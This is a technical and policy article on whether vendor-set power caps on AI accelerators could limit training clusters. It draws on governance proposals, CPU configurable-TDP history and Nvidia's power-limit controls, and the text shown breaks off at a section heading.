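# Configurable power caps on AI accelerators as limits on training clusters

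## Why anyone would limit AI training through chip power

A power cap is a limit, in watts, on the electricity a processor may draw. Nearly every modern processor has one, and on many of them, including the chips that companies use to train AI, an administrator can raise or lower it through software. Data-centre operators use power caps to stay within the limits of a room's cooling and a building's electrical supply. But a chip that draws less power generally computes more slowly, and large AI models take enormous amounts of computation to train, so power caps might also be used to slow AI training. However, the company whose training would be slowed usually owns the chips and configures them itself.

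### Accelerators, clusters and firmware

Training an AI model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until its outputs fit a large body of data. A model can have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. Almost all of the work is multiplication and addition, and an accelerator is a processor built for that arithmetic. Most accelerators are data-centre versions of the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip first designed to draw images, which does thousands of small calculations at the same time. Papers on AI governance usually measure capacity in "H100-equivalents", after Nvidia's 2022 H100 GPU, even when the machines are newer and faster.

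No single accelerator could train a leading model in a useful time, so developers network many of them into a training cluster, where each does a share of the arithmetic and exchanges results with the rest. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gave more than 100,000 H100s as an example of what a leading developer uses, and noted that the computation in the largest training runs had grown more than fourfold a year over the previous decade. Clusters of this size use a lot of electricity. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) put the draw of 10,000 H100-equivalents at about 10 megawatts, or roughly a kilowatt for each chip and its share of the surrounding equipment.

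Two parties matter for any limit on such a machine, the vendor and the owner. The vendor, such as Nvidia or AMD, designs the chip. The owner possesses and administers the machines, and may be an AI developer or a cloud company that rents them to tenants.

Firmware sits between the two. It is low-level software, stored on a device, that controls basic functions such as start-up, clock speed and power. Vendors often sign it cryptographically, so that the device runs only firmware with the vendor's signature.

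### Why power, clock speed and computation move together

A processor works in time with a clock, an electrical signal that on an H100 ticks a little under two billion times a second. In each tick, an arithmetic unit can finish a fixed number of operations. The chip's peak rate of computation is then a simple product:

rate = number of arithmetic units × operations per unit per tick × clock frequency

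The chip's design fixes the first two terms, so software can vary only the clock frequency. The operations that matter for AI are floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single arithmetic steps on non-integer numbers, and their rate is measured in FLOPs per second (FLOP/s). An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the 16-bit number formats common in training.

Every operation also costs energy, because the transistors charge and discharge tiny electrical capacitances as they switch. To a good approximation,

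power ≈ *a* × *C* × *V*² × *f* + leakage

where *a* is the share of the circuitry that switches in a given tick, *C* its capacitance, *V* the supply voltage and *f* the clock frequency. Leakage is current that flows whether or not the chip is computing. Slowing the clock lowers *f* directly. It usually allows a lower voltage as well, since slower switching needs less of it, and the voltage enters as a square. Suppose the clock and the voltage both fall by 10 per cent. The switching part of the power falls to 0.9³, or about 73 per cent of what it was, while the peak rate of computation falls only to 90 per cent. Real chips depart from this cube rule, because the voltage has a floor and the memory has a power draw of its own, but the direction holds: more speed costs disproportionately more power.

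To enforce a power cap, sensors measure how much power the chip draws. When the draw exceeds the cap, the firmware lowers the chip's clock speed and voltage until the draw is back under the cap. The cap does not affect a chip that already draws less.

Manufacturers publish a thermal design power (TDP) for each chip, which is the heat in watts that its cooling must be able to remove under sustained load. Some processors have a configurable TDP, which lets the same chip run at a nominal, lower or higher rated power. On accelerators, the power setting is the current limit in watts, which an administrator can change. The power ceiling, which the vendor fixes, is the highest value an administrator can choose.

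### Total computation, rate and watts

A rule about AI training could count FLOP, FLOP/s or watts. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) treats total FLOP as a proxy for what a trained model may be able to do, and FLOP/s as a measure of a cluster's training capacity. A cluster of 10,000 H100s has a combined peak of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. If 40 per cent of that peak goes into useful work, the cluster reaches a total of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days. If every chip runs a fifth slower, the same total takes 36 days. A limit on total FLOP set below 10²⁵ forbids the run at either speed, whereas a limit on FLOP/s makes it take longer.

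A limit in watts is even less direct. The rate of computation equals the power multiplied by the chip's efficiency, in FLOP per joule. On the figures above, an H100 at full load performs about 10¹² FLOP per joule, counting its share of the server's power. A later chip with twice the efficiency could do twice the computation under the same cap, so converting a cap in watts to a limit on computation requires knowing which chip it applies to.

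Existing rules have mostly been based on the total number of operations. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). A US executive order of October 2023 instead used a rate for computing clusters, requiring reports on those above 10²⁰ operations per second if their network was also fast enough. President Trump's administration revoked the order in January 2025. Proposals for international agreements go further and would forbid some activities outright. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight of these proposals and found that four name a threshold. All four cap the total computation in a training run, at levels ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Two of the four also cap the rate of computation, at 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP/s, the peak rates of 10,000 and 100,000 H100s respectively.

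### Why hardware

People who want such limits worry about several dangers. O'Gara and colleagues list misuse in cyberattacks and biological weapons, military use that makes armed conflict more likely, and loss of human control over AI systems. Supporters of limits would presumably prefer to restrict dangerous abilities directly. But tests of a model's abilities come after at least some of its training, and Al Ramiah and colleagues object that such tests cannot find dangers nobody has thought to test for. A regulator can set a numerical limit on computation before training begins.

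Computing power is also easier to control than the other ingredients of AI, because chips are physical objects that only one company can hold at a time, while data and algorithms can be copied freely across borders. Ansari gives the usual summary, that computation is detectable (large training runs need buildings and a great deal of electricity), excludable (a government can deny access to chips) and quantifiable. A few companies also dominate the supply chain, which makes control easier. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators need, and that one Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced production. Rules aimed at AI chips would leave most electronics unaffected, since high-end AI chips for data centres made up less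 than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced, according to a figure for 2023 cited by O'Gara and colleagues.

A law could limit training without building the limit into the chip, by requiring developers to stay below a set threshold and report what they do. Governments have taken this approach so far. Ansari objects that these arrangements rely on the developers' own figures, with no independent technical way to check them. This concern has led to interest in hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions built into a chip or its firmware to enforce or verify a rule about its use. O'Gara and colleagues think these mechanisms would be most valuable between rivals. A company or country that suspects others of cheating has a reason to cheat first, and a check that everyone trusts would remove that reason.

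Any fixed compute threshold goes out of date, whatever mechanism enforces it, because better algorithms keep lowering the computation needed for a given level of ability. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept this and want regulators to be able to revise the thresholds quickly.

### Proposals to cap computation

The strictest detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released before the paper, took about four times the 10²⁴ limit. So that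 inspectors could check compliance, the treaty would confine any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, to monitored facilities, where inspectors would at first have continuing physical access. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

Al Ramiah and colleagues would have the chip itself do more of the enforcement. Their "Compute Pause Button" includes a tamper-proof FLOP cap, which is hardware that counts the operations an accelerator performs and halts it at an authorised total. They expect this to need several years of research.

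In 2026 the debate moved closer to government, though most of the proposals did not rely on chips. In July a bill in the US Congress proposed to let the Department of Homeland Security order the throttling or shutdown of models that cost $100 million or more to train, with fines of up to $20 million a day (James, 2026, *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*). Around the same time, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) responded with options that include requiring companies to devote a minimum share of their computation, perhaps 70 per cent, to serving outside customers, with compliance checked by third-party auditors who have access inside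 the companies. In November, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) developed the idea into regular audited disclosures of how each company divides its computation, with a cap on the share used to make models more capable.

The politics are unsettled. In *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, Hsiao (2026) reported in September that President Trump had rejected a slowdown, arguing that America must stay ahead of China, and that the executive who had proposed the slowdown conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries might be unachievable.

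### The argument for a power cap

Researchers in this field have already considered cutting off or monitoring electrical power. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) note that a chip without power cannot train anything, and they judge that unplugging a data centre would be feasible within a year. They recommend it only in emergencies, because the same chips do valuable work that an agreement would permit. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten surveyed include monitoring power consumption to find hidden facilities.

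A cap on each chip's power would be an intermediate option between running a data centre at full operation and unplugging it. None of the proposals in that survey includes one. The hardware-level controls it lists are restrictions on networking, restrictions on the rate and numerical precision of computation, and kill switches. Ansari's catalogue of 20 hardware mechanisms includes measuring power but not capping it.

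The idea is still attractive because the control already exists. Accelerators in data centres today have power settings and power ceilings, so a vendor that wanted to slow its chips, or was told to by a government, might only have to choose a lower setting. By contrast, Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip governance mechanisms, and that chips with these mechanisms would take another four years to spread widely enough.

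No advocate has spelled this idea out, so the argument below is a reconstruction. Its conclusion is that a cap set by the vendor can durably limit a training cluster even though the cluster's owner controls the configuration. Hardly any limit holds against everyone forever, so a limit counts as durable here if a stated kind of owner cannot lift it, or cannot lift it unnoticed, for a stated time. The argument has five premises.

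1. Fewer watts per chip means less training computation. The cap has to slow the arithmetic of real training runs, and by enough to matter.

2. Limiting each chip limits the cluster. A developer cares about the output of the whole machine over the whole run, so the loss on each accelerator has to carry through to that total.

3. The owner cannot lift the cap. Since the owner's administrators can change the power setting, this premise concerns the power ceiling and the signed firmware that holds it in place.

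4. Outsiders can tell whether the cap is in force. A regulator or a rival government might rely on attestation, a signed report from a device about its own identity and the firmware it is running, or on measurements taken at the site.

5. Someone has the authority to set the cap, and owners will accept chips that carry it. The vendor could act on its own account or because a law obliges it to, and in either case its customers would have to go on buying and running chips that are slower than they could be.

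## Configurable TDP and who chooses the mode

Capping a training cluster through its chips would require the vendor to control a chip's power draw after selling it. Vendors have more than a decade of experience with a related feature in CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run a computer's operating system. Intel and AMD both announced CPUs with more than one official power rating in 2011, and public manuals detail who may choose between the ratings.

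### One chip, several ratings

Before configurable TDP, an Intel CPU had a single TDP. Intel guaranteed that a 35-watt chip would run properly in a laptop that could remove 35 watts of heat. *Ivy Bridge Configurable TDP Detailed* (Shimpi, 2011) pointed out that the chip could not take advantage of any cooling beyond that. According to AnandTech's *Ivy Bridge*, Intel planned to bring notebook chips down from 35–45 watts to 10–20 watts, which allows thinner machines but sacrifices peak performance. Yet such a laptop might spend much of its day in a docking station with enough cooling for a faster chip.

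Intel responded with configurable TDP, introduced in its 2012 Core processors, code-named Ivy Bridge. Intel called the lower rating "cTDP down" and the higher one "cTDP up". Shimpi's preview gave the chips for thin laptops a nominal rating of 17 watts, a lower rating of 13 watts and a higher one of 33. TechSpot's *Configurable TDP & Other Power Optimizations* lists 14 and 25 watts as the lower and higher ratings for the same class of chip, so Intel seems to have revised the figures before launch.

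Changing the mode alters the rated power and the base frequency, which is the clock speed the vendor guarantees under sustained heavy work at that power. *Power Management of the Third Generation Intel Core Micro Architecture*, a set of chip conference slides by the Intel engineers Jahagirdar, George and colleagues (2012), described the extra modes as additional guaranteed frequencies within the same part. A laptop could switch between them while running, for instance when its user docked it.

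Configurable TDP is still in use, though Intel has renamed the modes. Intel (2026) lists a base frequency for each mode of its Core Series 3 laptop chips: Minimum Assured Power, Processor Base Power and Maximum Assured Power.

| Processor | Lower mode | Nominal | Higher mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivy Bridge for thin laptops (Shimpi) | 13 W | 17 W | 33 W |
| Ivy Bridge for thin laptops (TechSpot) | 14 W | 17 W | 25 W |
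| Ivy Bridge "extreme edition" (Shimpi, TechSpot) | 45 W | 55 W | 65 W |
| Core Series 3, faster cores (Intel) | 10 W, 1.0 GHz | 15 W, 1.5 GHz | 28 W, 2.5 GHz |

In 2011 AMD offered ordinary buyers of its Opteron server chips a configurable TDP, which it called "TDP Power Cap". Its engineers had for years tuned chips to individual customers' power needs, but only for those who bought servers by the thousand, according to eWeek's *AMD Bulldozer Opterons Will Feature TDP Capping Technology*. With the new feature, a buyer could lower the TDP of almost any model to fit the server's power requirements, according to AnandTech's *Details on AMD Bulldozer Opterons to Feature Configurable TDP*. Buyers could set the cap in one-watt steps, with at most 64 settings, according to AnandTech's *Bulldozer's Power Management*. AMD's *Opteron 4000 QRG*, a short guide to the chips, advertised that the cap would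 "put the customer in control".

Configurable TDP remains in AMD's current EPYC server line, where some models go as low as 70 watts. According to AMD (2024), some EPYC models have a TDP of 400 watts but never draw that much, which matters to anyone who would regulate by rated power. AMD rates them high so that server builders will provide generous cooling and current.

### Turbo, power limits and frequency scaling

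Several other mechanisms raise and lower a CPU's power, and they operate at the same time as the configurable mode.

Turbo boost raises the clock above the base frequency automatically, for as long as temperature, current and power allow. It exploits the fact that a heat sink takes time to warm up, so a chip that has been idle can exceed its TDP for a while without overheating. Rotem (2011), describing the Intel generation before Ivy Bridge, gave the rule by which the chip keeps account of this:

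*E*ₙ₊₁ = *α* × *E*ₙ + (1 − *α*) × (TDP − *P*ₙ) × Δ*t*

Here *E* is an energy budget, *P*ₙ is the power drawn in the latest interval Δ*t*, and *α* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly the effect of earlier intervals fades. The budget grows while the chip draws less than its TDP and shrinks while it draws more. Once the budget is gone, the chip must reduce its power to its TDP. According to Rotem's slides, the longest burst lasts about a minute.

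Two adjustable power limits control these bursts. PL1 is the long-term limit and normally equals the rated power, while PL2 is a higher limit for short periods. A time constant determines how long the chip may stay above PL1. On the 15-watt chip in Intel's 2026 datasheet, the hardware default for PL2 is 1.25 times PL1, or 18.75 watts. If the chip has been nearly idle and then draws 18.75 watts continuously, a weighted average of its power like the one in Rotem's formula reaches 15 watts after about 1.6 time constants. The hardware's default time constant is one second, so the burst lasts less than two seconds. Intel recommends 28 seconds, which would lengthen the burst to about 45 seconds.

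Operating systems use ordinary frequency scaling to save power when there is little to do. On AMD's server chips, the operating system selects either the base frequency or one of two slower states. When it selects the base frequency and boost is on, a controller on the chip raises the clock as far as it can. The controller always keeps the chip within its TDP, or within a different TDP if someone has configured one.

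The configurable mode sets the level of sustained power, and the other mechanisms operate relative to that level. According to Intel, changing the mode also changes the chip's turbo power limits but not its highest turbo frequency, so a chip in its 10-watt mode can still briefly run at full speed. Such bursts would hardly matter in AI training, which keeps processors busy for weeks, so a cap meant to slow training would have to limit sustained power, as configurable TDP does.

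### The vendor's list of levels

An Intel chip stores its power levels in registers, small memory cells that software can read and in some cases write. Intel's programming manual for Ivy Bridge describes a field that holds the number of additional levels (none, one or two). Each additional level has a power, a clock multiplier, and the lowest and highest power settings it allows. Intel's *Model-Specific Registers (MSRs)* marks all of these as read-only, so the chip's owner can look them up but cannot edit them. The datasheet for the 12th generation of Core processors also marks level 1 and level 2 as read-only, and in March Intel (2026) still listed the corresponding registers for its Core Ultra 200V laptop chips.

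The vendor's numbers are not always a ceiling. PL1 and PL2 are separate from the list of levels, and on some products they can be set far higher. PC Gamer's *Asus adds Intel Baseline Profile to the latest BIOS files* reported on a motherboard that set both limits to 4,095 watts for the Core i5-13600K, a desktop chip that Intel sells unlocked for enthusiasts, instead of Intel's 125 and 181 watts. No desktop CPU draws close to 4,095 watts, so the chip effectively had no power limit. Asus later added a profile named after Intel's baseline, but it still set PL1, the long-term limit, to 181 watts instead of 125.

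AMD is stricter with its server chips. It says that nobody can overclock its recent EPYC processors (run them faster than their specification) because the controller on the chip makes every decision about frequency. A published power rating can therefore be anything from a recommendation to a hard limit, depending on the product.

### What the computer maker exposes

Intel says in a support article that a computer manufacturer may change a processor's base frequency and TDP within the values on its specification page, depending on the design of the case and cooler. An Intel support agent wrote in a forum reply that only manufacturers can use these options, so two computers with the same processor may have different base frequencies. In 2012, Jahagirdar and colleagues had presented configurable TDP as a feature for both manufacturers and end users. The two accounts are compatible if end users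 can choose a mode only where the manufacturer has provided a way to do so.

Manufacturers do this through the BIOS, the firmware that starts a computer. In the Dell forum thread *Set configurable TDP "cTDP"* (2021), a customer asked in March where to find the setting on an AMD EPYC server. A responder replied that, as far as they knew, the server lacked the feature. In October the customer reported that a newer BIOS included it, so Dell had used a firmware update to add a power control to machines its customers already owned. Intel's article *Unable to Set BIOS Configuration Thermal Design Power (TDP) to Level 2* likewise tells owners of Xeon server chips to contact the motherboard maker if the board will not switch to a particular level.

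### What the administrator can choose

On servers, the manufacturer usually leaves the choice to the administrator. Lenovo's firmware for AMD servers has three options. "Auto" keeps the chip's standard TDP, "Maximum" selects the highest value the chip allows, which is usually above the standard one, and "Manual" lets the administrator enter a number. If that number is above the chip's maximum, the firmware reduces it to the maximum. The administrator can make this choice only before the operating system starts. A separate package power limit can be changed while the server is running and can be set much lower, but it cannot exceed the configured TDP.

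Dell offers minimum, nominal and maximum TDP modes on its AMD servers, and a change takes effect after a restart (Dell (2023)). The administrator can change the mode in the BIOS menu or remotely. The administrator can also set a power cap for the whole server, which stays the same when the TDP changes. Dell's recommended BIOS settings for best performance on its newer AMD servers set configurable TDP to "Maximum" in several profiles. An owner who has paid for a fast processor and can cool it will generally want the highest mode.

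Intel's server chips have a more elaborate version, in which a profile can change the number of active cores as well as the power and base frequency. Pattan and Hunt, in *Intel Speed Select Technology*, show a Xeon with a 300-watt profile at 1.7 GHz and two 275-watt profiles at 1.4 and 1.5 GHz, both with fewer cores active. Changing the profile can also make the remaining cores faster. In an example from the Linux kernel documentation's *Intel(R) Speed Select Technology User Guide*, switching off some cores raises the guaranteed frequency of the rest from 2.6 to 2.8 GHz.

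The administrator of such a server can lock a profile in the BIOS, which prevents the operating system from switching it. Otherwise, anyone with full administrative rights in the operating system can change the profile while the machine runs. Newer generations also allow changes from a remote management console.

### A lock that lasts until the next restart

According to Intel's documentation, the Ivy Bridge register that selects the current TDP level has a lock bit. Once that bit is set, the register can't be changed until a reset. A manufacturer could use it to keep a stray program from selecting a mode that produces more heat than a laptop's fan can remove.

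This lock is unsuitable for a regulator because it lasts only until the next reset. The BIOS then sets the level again, so whoever controls the BIOS settings chooses the level at every start. A server may run for months between restarts, but its owner chooses when to restart it. The Linux guide treats a locked system as routine and suggests looking for a BIOS option or asking the system vendor.

The lock could be effective against a cloud tenant who controls only the operating system of a rented server, because that tenant cannot switch a profile that the cloud company has fixed in the BIOS. This would help limit a training cluster only if the developer rented the cluster and the cloud company wanted to enforce the limit. A developer that owns its cluster would also control the BIOS, so it could change the profile itself.

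Vendors designed configurable TDP for cooling and electrical supply, so none of this is a flaw in the feature. It made sense to let laptop builders and server room administrators choose the mode, since they know what their fans and rooms can handle. Each party could assume that the next one wanted the machine to run well. A mode is a choice within a range, so a vendor that wanted to restrict an unwilling owner would have to narrow that range.

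The vendor already has that power when it makes the chip. Intel decides which models get additional TDP levels, and its registers allow for a processor with none. Shimpi expected Intel to use configurable TDP to persuade customers to buy more expensive models. A vendor could also sell a chip with only the low rating. As the Asus motherboard shows, the chip, or firmware that the owner cannot replace, would then have to reject any higher value.

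## Power settings and ceilings on AI accelerators

Accelerators have adjustable power ratings too. Nvidia's 2023 datasheet for the H100 gives a maximum TDP of "Up to 700W (configurable)" for the version that server makers mount on a shared board, four or eight to a server. The plug-in card version is rated at 300 to 350 watts, also configurable. The card's rated peak computing speed is about three-quarters of the other version's, with at most half the power.

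Later generations have much higher ratings. Nvidia's *HGX B200 PCF Summary*, a product carbon footprint report, lists the B200 as configurable up to 1,000 watts. The server maker Supermicro rates the newer B300 at 1,100 watts in an air-cooled system, while the technology site Wccftech lists a maximum of 1,400 watts for the same generation. Liquid cooling can remove more heat, which probably explains the difference.

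A vendor can also change a rating late in a chip's development. According to *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* in Tom's Hardware, Nvidia raised the rating of its Rubin GPU from 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts before launch. Hashrate Index, a company blog, gives both figures for the finished chip, about 1.8 kilowatts in an efficient mode and 2.3 in a fast one.

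| Accelerator | Rated power |
|---|---|
| H100, plug-in card (Nvidia) | 300–350 W, configurable |
| H100, board-mounted (Nvidia) | up to 700 W, configurable |
| B200 (Nvidia) | up to 1,000 W, configurable |
| B300, air-cooled server (Supermicro) | 1,100 W |
| B300 generation, highest rating (Wccftech) | up to 1,400 W |
| Rubin (Tom's Hardware, Hashrate Index) | about 1,800 W or 2,300 W, by mode |

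AMD's Instinct accelerators, the main rivals to Nvidia's, also let an administrator set a power cap.

### Requested and enforced limits

An Nvidia accelerator accepts any power cap within a range, whereas Intel's CPUs have at most a few fixed power levels. Administrators set the cap with nvidia-smi, a command-line program that comes with Nvidia's driver (the software through which an operating system controls the chip).

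Nvidia's manual for the program distinguishes several limits. The minimum and maximum power limits mark the ends of the range. The requested limit is the value that an administrator has chosen, and the default limit applies if nobody has chosen one. The enforced limit is the one actually in force. In newer products the GPU shares a module with a CPU and other components, and for the module as a whole Nvidia gives this rule:

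enforced limit = the lowest of the requested limit and various other limits

If an administrator requests 650 watts while another limit is set at 600, the enforced limit is 600 watts, and raising the request to 700 changes nothing. When the lowest limit applies, anyone who controls one of the limits can hold the power down, whatever the others choose. A vendor-set cap would need this property. However, Nvidia does not list the limits other than the administrator's request or identify who controls them.

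Nvidia's "GPU Ceiling Power Limit" is, despite its name, an adjustable setting, and the power ceiling above it is called the "Max Power Limit". Nvidia's manual also defines the GPU's "current" limit as the value that software requested and its "requested" limit as the value in force. These two definitions appear to be swapped, because the manual defines the module's limits the other way round.

An administrator can set a limit for the GPU alone or for the whole module. Recent versions of the tool add a third setting, the GPU's base power, which is the most the GPU may draw without using power available to another component, such as the CPU. The GPU can exceed this level when the CPU is using little power, so lowering the base power alone would not firmly cap the GPU.

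Changing any of these settings requires root access (full administrative rights in the operating system). Ordinary users get a permission error, according to Nvidia's *Device Commands*, the reference for the programming library underneath nvidia-smi. A request outside the permitted range also fails. The nvidia-smi tool has no option for raising the maximum, so an owner who wanted to do that would have to get around the chip's signed firmware.

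### How long a setting lasts

Nvidia's *Driver Persistence* (2024) groups an accelerator's settings by how long they last and puts the software power cap, which an administrator sets, in the shortest-lived group. The cap lasts only while the driver keeps that GPU initialised. On a Linux server without a display, the driver by default shuts down its connection to the GPU when the last program using the GPU exits. The cap is then lost, even though the server has not restarted, and the next program starts at the default limit.

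Administrators can keep the setting from one job to the next by running Nvidia's "persistence daemon", a background program that holds the GPU open without giving it any work. A restart still erases the setting. The limit for a whole module also returns to its default when the driver unloads.

Some other settings persist after a restart. For example, each board stores its memory's error-correction mode in the inforom, a small storage area on the board. Nvidia could presumably store an administrator's power limit in the same way. The inforom already contains a block of power management data, although Nvidia's manual does not describe the contents of that block.

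The default and maximum power limits therefore matter more than the power setting for limiting a training cluster. If a vendor lowered only the default, accelerators would slow down only for owners who never change the setting. Other owners could raise it, up to the maximum, each time the machine started.

### How the chip stays under its limit

Several control algorithms in an accelerator's firmware enforce its power and temperature limits, according to *Datacenter Energy Optimized Power Profiles*, a paper by Nvidia engineers (Narayanaswamy, Patel and colleagues, 2025). The power algorithm is a loop that holds the clock below the frequency software has requested for as long as the draw would otherwise exceed the enforced limit, then lets the clock rise again.

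The power-control loop responds to how much power the chip draws, regardless of what it is computing. A program that keeps most of the arithmetic units switching will reach the limit at a lower clock speed than one that spends much of its time waiting for memory. The same cap can therefore slow one training run and barely affect another.

Nvidia's tool shows an administrator why a chip is running below full speed. It lists the possible reasons, including the power cap, high temperature and an external signal, and counts in microseconds how long each has held the clock down. Another listed reason is "sync boost", which applies when an administrator has grouped several GPUs so that they all run at the frequency the slowest can reach. A cap on one chip in the group therefore slows the others.

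Administrators can also limit the clock directly by locking it to a chosen range of frequencies. This lock, too, disappears when the machine restarts or the driver reloads. Rubin and later chips have another control that shifts the whole voltage-frequency curve, so that the chip runs at a lower clock speed for a given voltage. Nvidia accepts only negative shifts, so the control cannot raise the clock speed above the normal curve. The control's stated purpose is to make performance more predictable.

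### The external power brake

The power brake is a hardware mechanism that can slow an accelerator much more abruptly. When it receives a signal from outside the chip, for instance from the server's power supply, it reduces the chip's core clocks by a factor of two or more. Overheating can trigger a hardware slowdown of the same size.

A slowdown of that size is far more drastic than the normal control loop's small adjustments. A server presumably needs such a mechanism to cut its demand immediately when a power supply fails and the remaining ones cannot carry the full load.

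The brake might appeal to a regulator because it acts in hardware and from outside the chip, but the signal to slow the chip comes from the owner's server. The vendor that built the brake has no documented way to apply it after selling the machine.

### Workload power profiles

Power limits, clock speeds, and settings for memory and connections to neighbouring chips all affect how much electricity an accelerator uses. Narayanaswamy and colleagues write that because these settings interact, most users adjust only a handful. With the B200, Nvidia introduced workload power profiles, which are ready-made combinations of settings for particular kinds of job.

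The two families of profile are Max-P, designed for the highest performance within the chip's TDP, and Max-Q, designed for the most work per watt. Nvidia initially offered one of each for training and one of each for inference (running a finished model), and was developing four more for scientific computing.

NVIDIA's *Components and Concepts* describes what a profile can adjust:

- the GPU's total power limit, and the ratio of its peak electrical draw to that limit
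- the highest clock frequency of the cores, and the frequency of the memory
- the balance between the chip's internal network and its computing blocks
- how soon idle links between GPUs go into a low-power state, and whether some links switch off altogether

Switching off links can free power for arithmetic. A well-chosen profile may therefore let a chip compute more under a given cap in watts. Nvidia's engineers measured energy savings of up to 15 per cent with little loss of performance.

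Different people control power settings at different layers of the software. At the lowest layer, firmware operates the individual controls. In the driver, one layer up, Nvidia's engineers define what each profile changes. Users and administrators select a profile through nvidia-smi or a related tool for data centres. At the top layer, an administrator can configure Mission Control, Nvidia's program for managing a whole data centre, to enforce a power policy across the site automatically. A cloud tenant can also name a profile when submitting a job to the scheduler, which assigns jobs to machines.

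Nvidia already sells accelerators with some power-related controls that the owner cannot adjust individually. These controls, in the driver layer, are closed to users "for security or intellectual property reasons", and users can change them only by choosing a profile. This is a limited precedent for a vendor-set cap, because the owner still chooses the profile.

When two users request conflicting profiles, the driver applies the one with the higher priority. If the profiles are compatible, the driver merges them and uses the higher-priority value for any setting that both change. Nvidia's tool lists requested and enforced profiles separately, so users can check whether their choice took effect. Priority only matters among requested profiles, and anyone with root access can remove a profile from the requested list.

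The switches that connect GPUs to one another also have power profiles. Nvidia's manual for these switches describes a "Compute" profile, which suits AI work and limits a switch to a power budget defined by Nvidia, and a "Networking" profile, which removes the limit.

Owners have a strong reason to use such features, because many sites have a fixed supply of electricity. Nvidia rates a 72-GPU rack of its Vera Rubin systems at 227 kilowatts for full performance, so one megawatt could supply four racks, or 288 GPUs. In an illustration for inference, Nvidia fits 400 GPUs into the same megawatt by combining efficient settings with software that moves power to the racks that need it. Nvidia says that for both training and inference, operators choose a validated profile and a power manager applies it to the participating GPUs. An operator who limits each chip to make room for more is trying to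 increase the site's total computation, while a regulator would want a cap to limit it.

### Power smoothing

Training also causes a problem for the electricity grid because thousands of accelerators work in step, so a cluster's demand can jump between idle and full power. Power stations may need between one and 90 minutes to respond to a sudden increase, according to NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI*. NVIDIA's GB300 systems address this with power smoothing, which combines three mechanisms.

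At the start of a job, a controller caps the power of each GPU and then raises the cap slowly enough for the grid to follow. While the job runs, capacitors in the rack's power supplies charge when demand is low and discharge when it is high. They store 65 joules for each GPU, which would last about a twentieth of a second at 1,400 watts, so they can even out only very fast swings. In a test with an earlier rack, they reduced the peak demand on the grid by 30 per cent during the training of a language model.

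If a job ends abruptly, special circuitry in the GPU keeps drawing power for a while, then gradually reduces its draw. An administrator can set a power floor as a percentage of the module's maximum power. With a floor of 50 per cent on a 1,000-watt module, the draw stays at or above 500 watts. The circuitry wears out with use, and Nvidia's tool shows how much of its life remains. A GPU with this feature can draw hundreds of watts while doing no training, so a high power reading is poor evidence of how much a cluster has computed.

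Unlike ordinary power limits, power smoothing has privilege levels, numbered 0, 1 and 2. Nvidia says that a higher level gives a user access to more information, but does not explain who gets each level. A user with sufficient permissions can also set "admin overrides", which take precedence over the values in the active profile. A vendor that wanted to prevent the owner from changing a power cap could use a similar scale and reserve the top level for itself. However, Nvidia's manual describes all three levels as belonging to "the user", and anyone with root access can change the main smoothing settings or turn the feature off.

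### Control through the server's management controller

Most servers contain a second, much smaller computer called a baseboard management controller. Staff can reach it over a separate network even when the main operating system is not running. Many of these controllers support Redfish, an industry standard for managing hardware remotely.

Narayanaswamy and colleagues describe Redfish as the interface administrators use to set power profiles. A data-centre operator could use it to change the profile on every machine running a job, for example when the electricity company asks for a temporary cut in demand. Tenants request profiles through the scheduler or the operating system. Both kinds of request go to the GPU's driver, which resolves conflicts between them. Nvidia also lets operators adjust power smoothing through Redfish.

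Redfish lets a cloud company change the profile of a rented accelerator without logging in to the tenant's operating system. Neither Redfish nor a BIOS lock gives this kind of control over a developer that owns its cluster.

Nvidia's manual has no statement on whether power profiles and smoothing settings survive a restart.

| Control | Who sets it | Survives a restart? | Can the owner raise it? |
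|---|---|---|---|
| Power setting, for GPU or module | Administrator | No | Yes, up to the maximum |
| Default power limit | Vendor | Yes | No, but the owner can override it with a higher setting |
| Maximum power limit (the power ceiling) | Vendor | Yes | Not with Nvidia's management tool |
| Clock lock | Administrator | No | Yes, within the chip's range |
| Power brake | Server hardware, such as the power supply | Depends on the external signal | Not a setting; full speed returns when the signal ends |
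| Workload power profile | Vendor defines it; administrator or tenant selects it | Not stated | Yes, by selecting another profile |
| Power smoothing | Administrator | Not stated | Yes, within set ranges |

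## How much training a power cap prevents

If a vendor capped the power of every accelerator in a cluster and the owner could not raise the cap, the effect on training would depend on how much slower each chip ran and whether the owner could compensate with more chips or more time. The first two premises of the argument for a cap concern these two factors. Computing centres, Nvidia and Meta have studied how accelerators perform under power limits, but their aim was to save electricity or get more computation from a fixed supply of it.

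### Why power falls faster than speed

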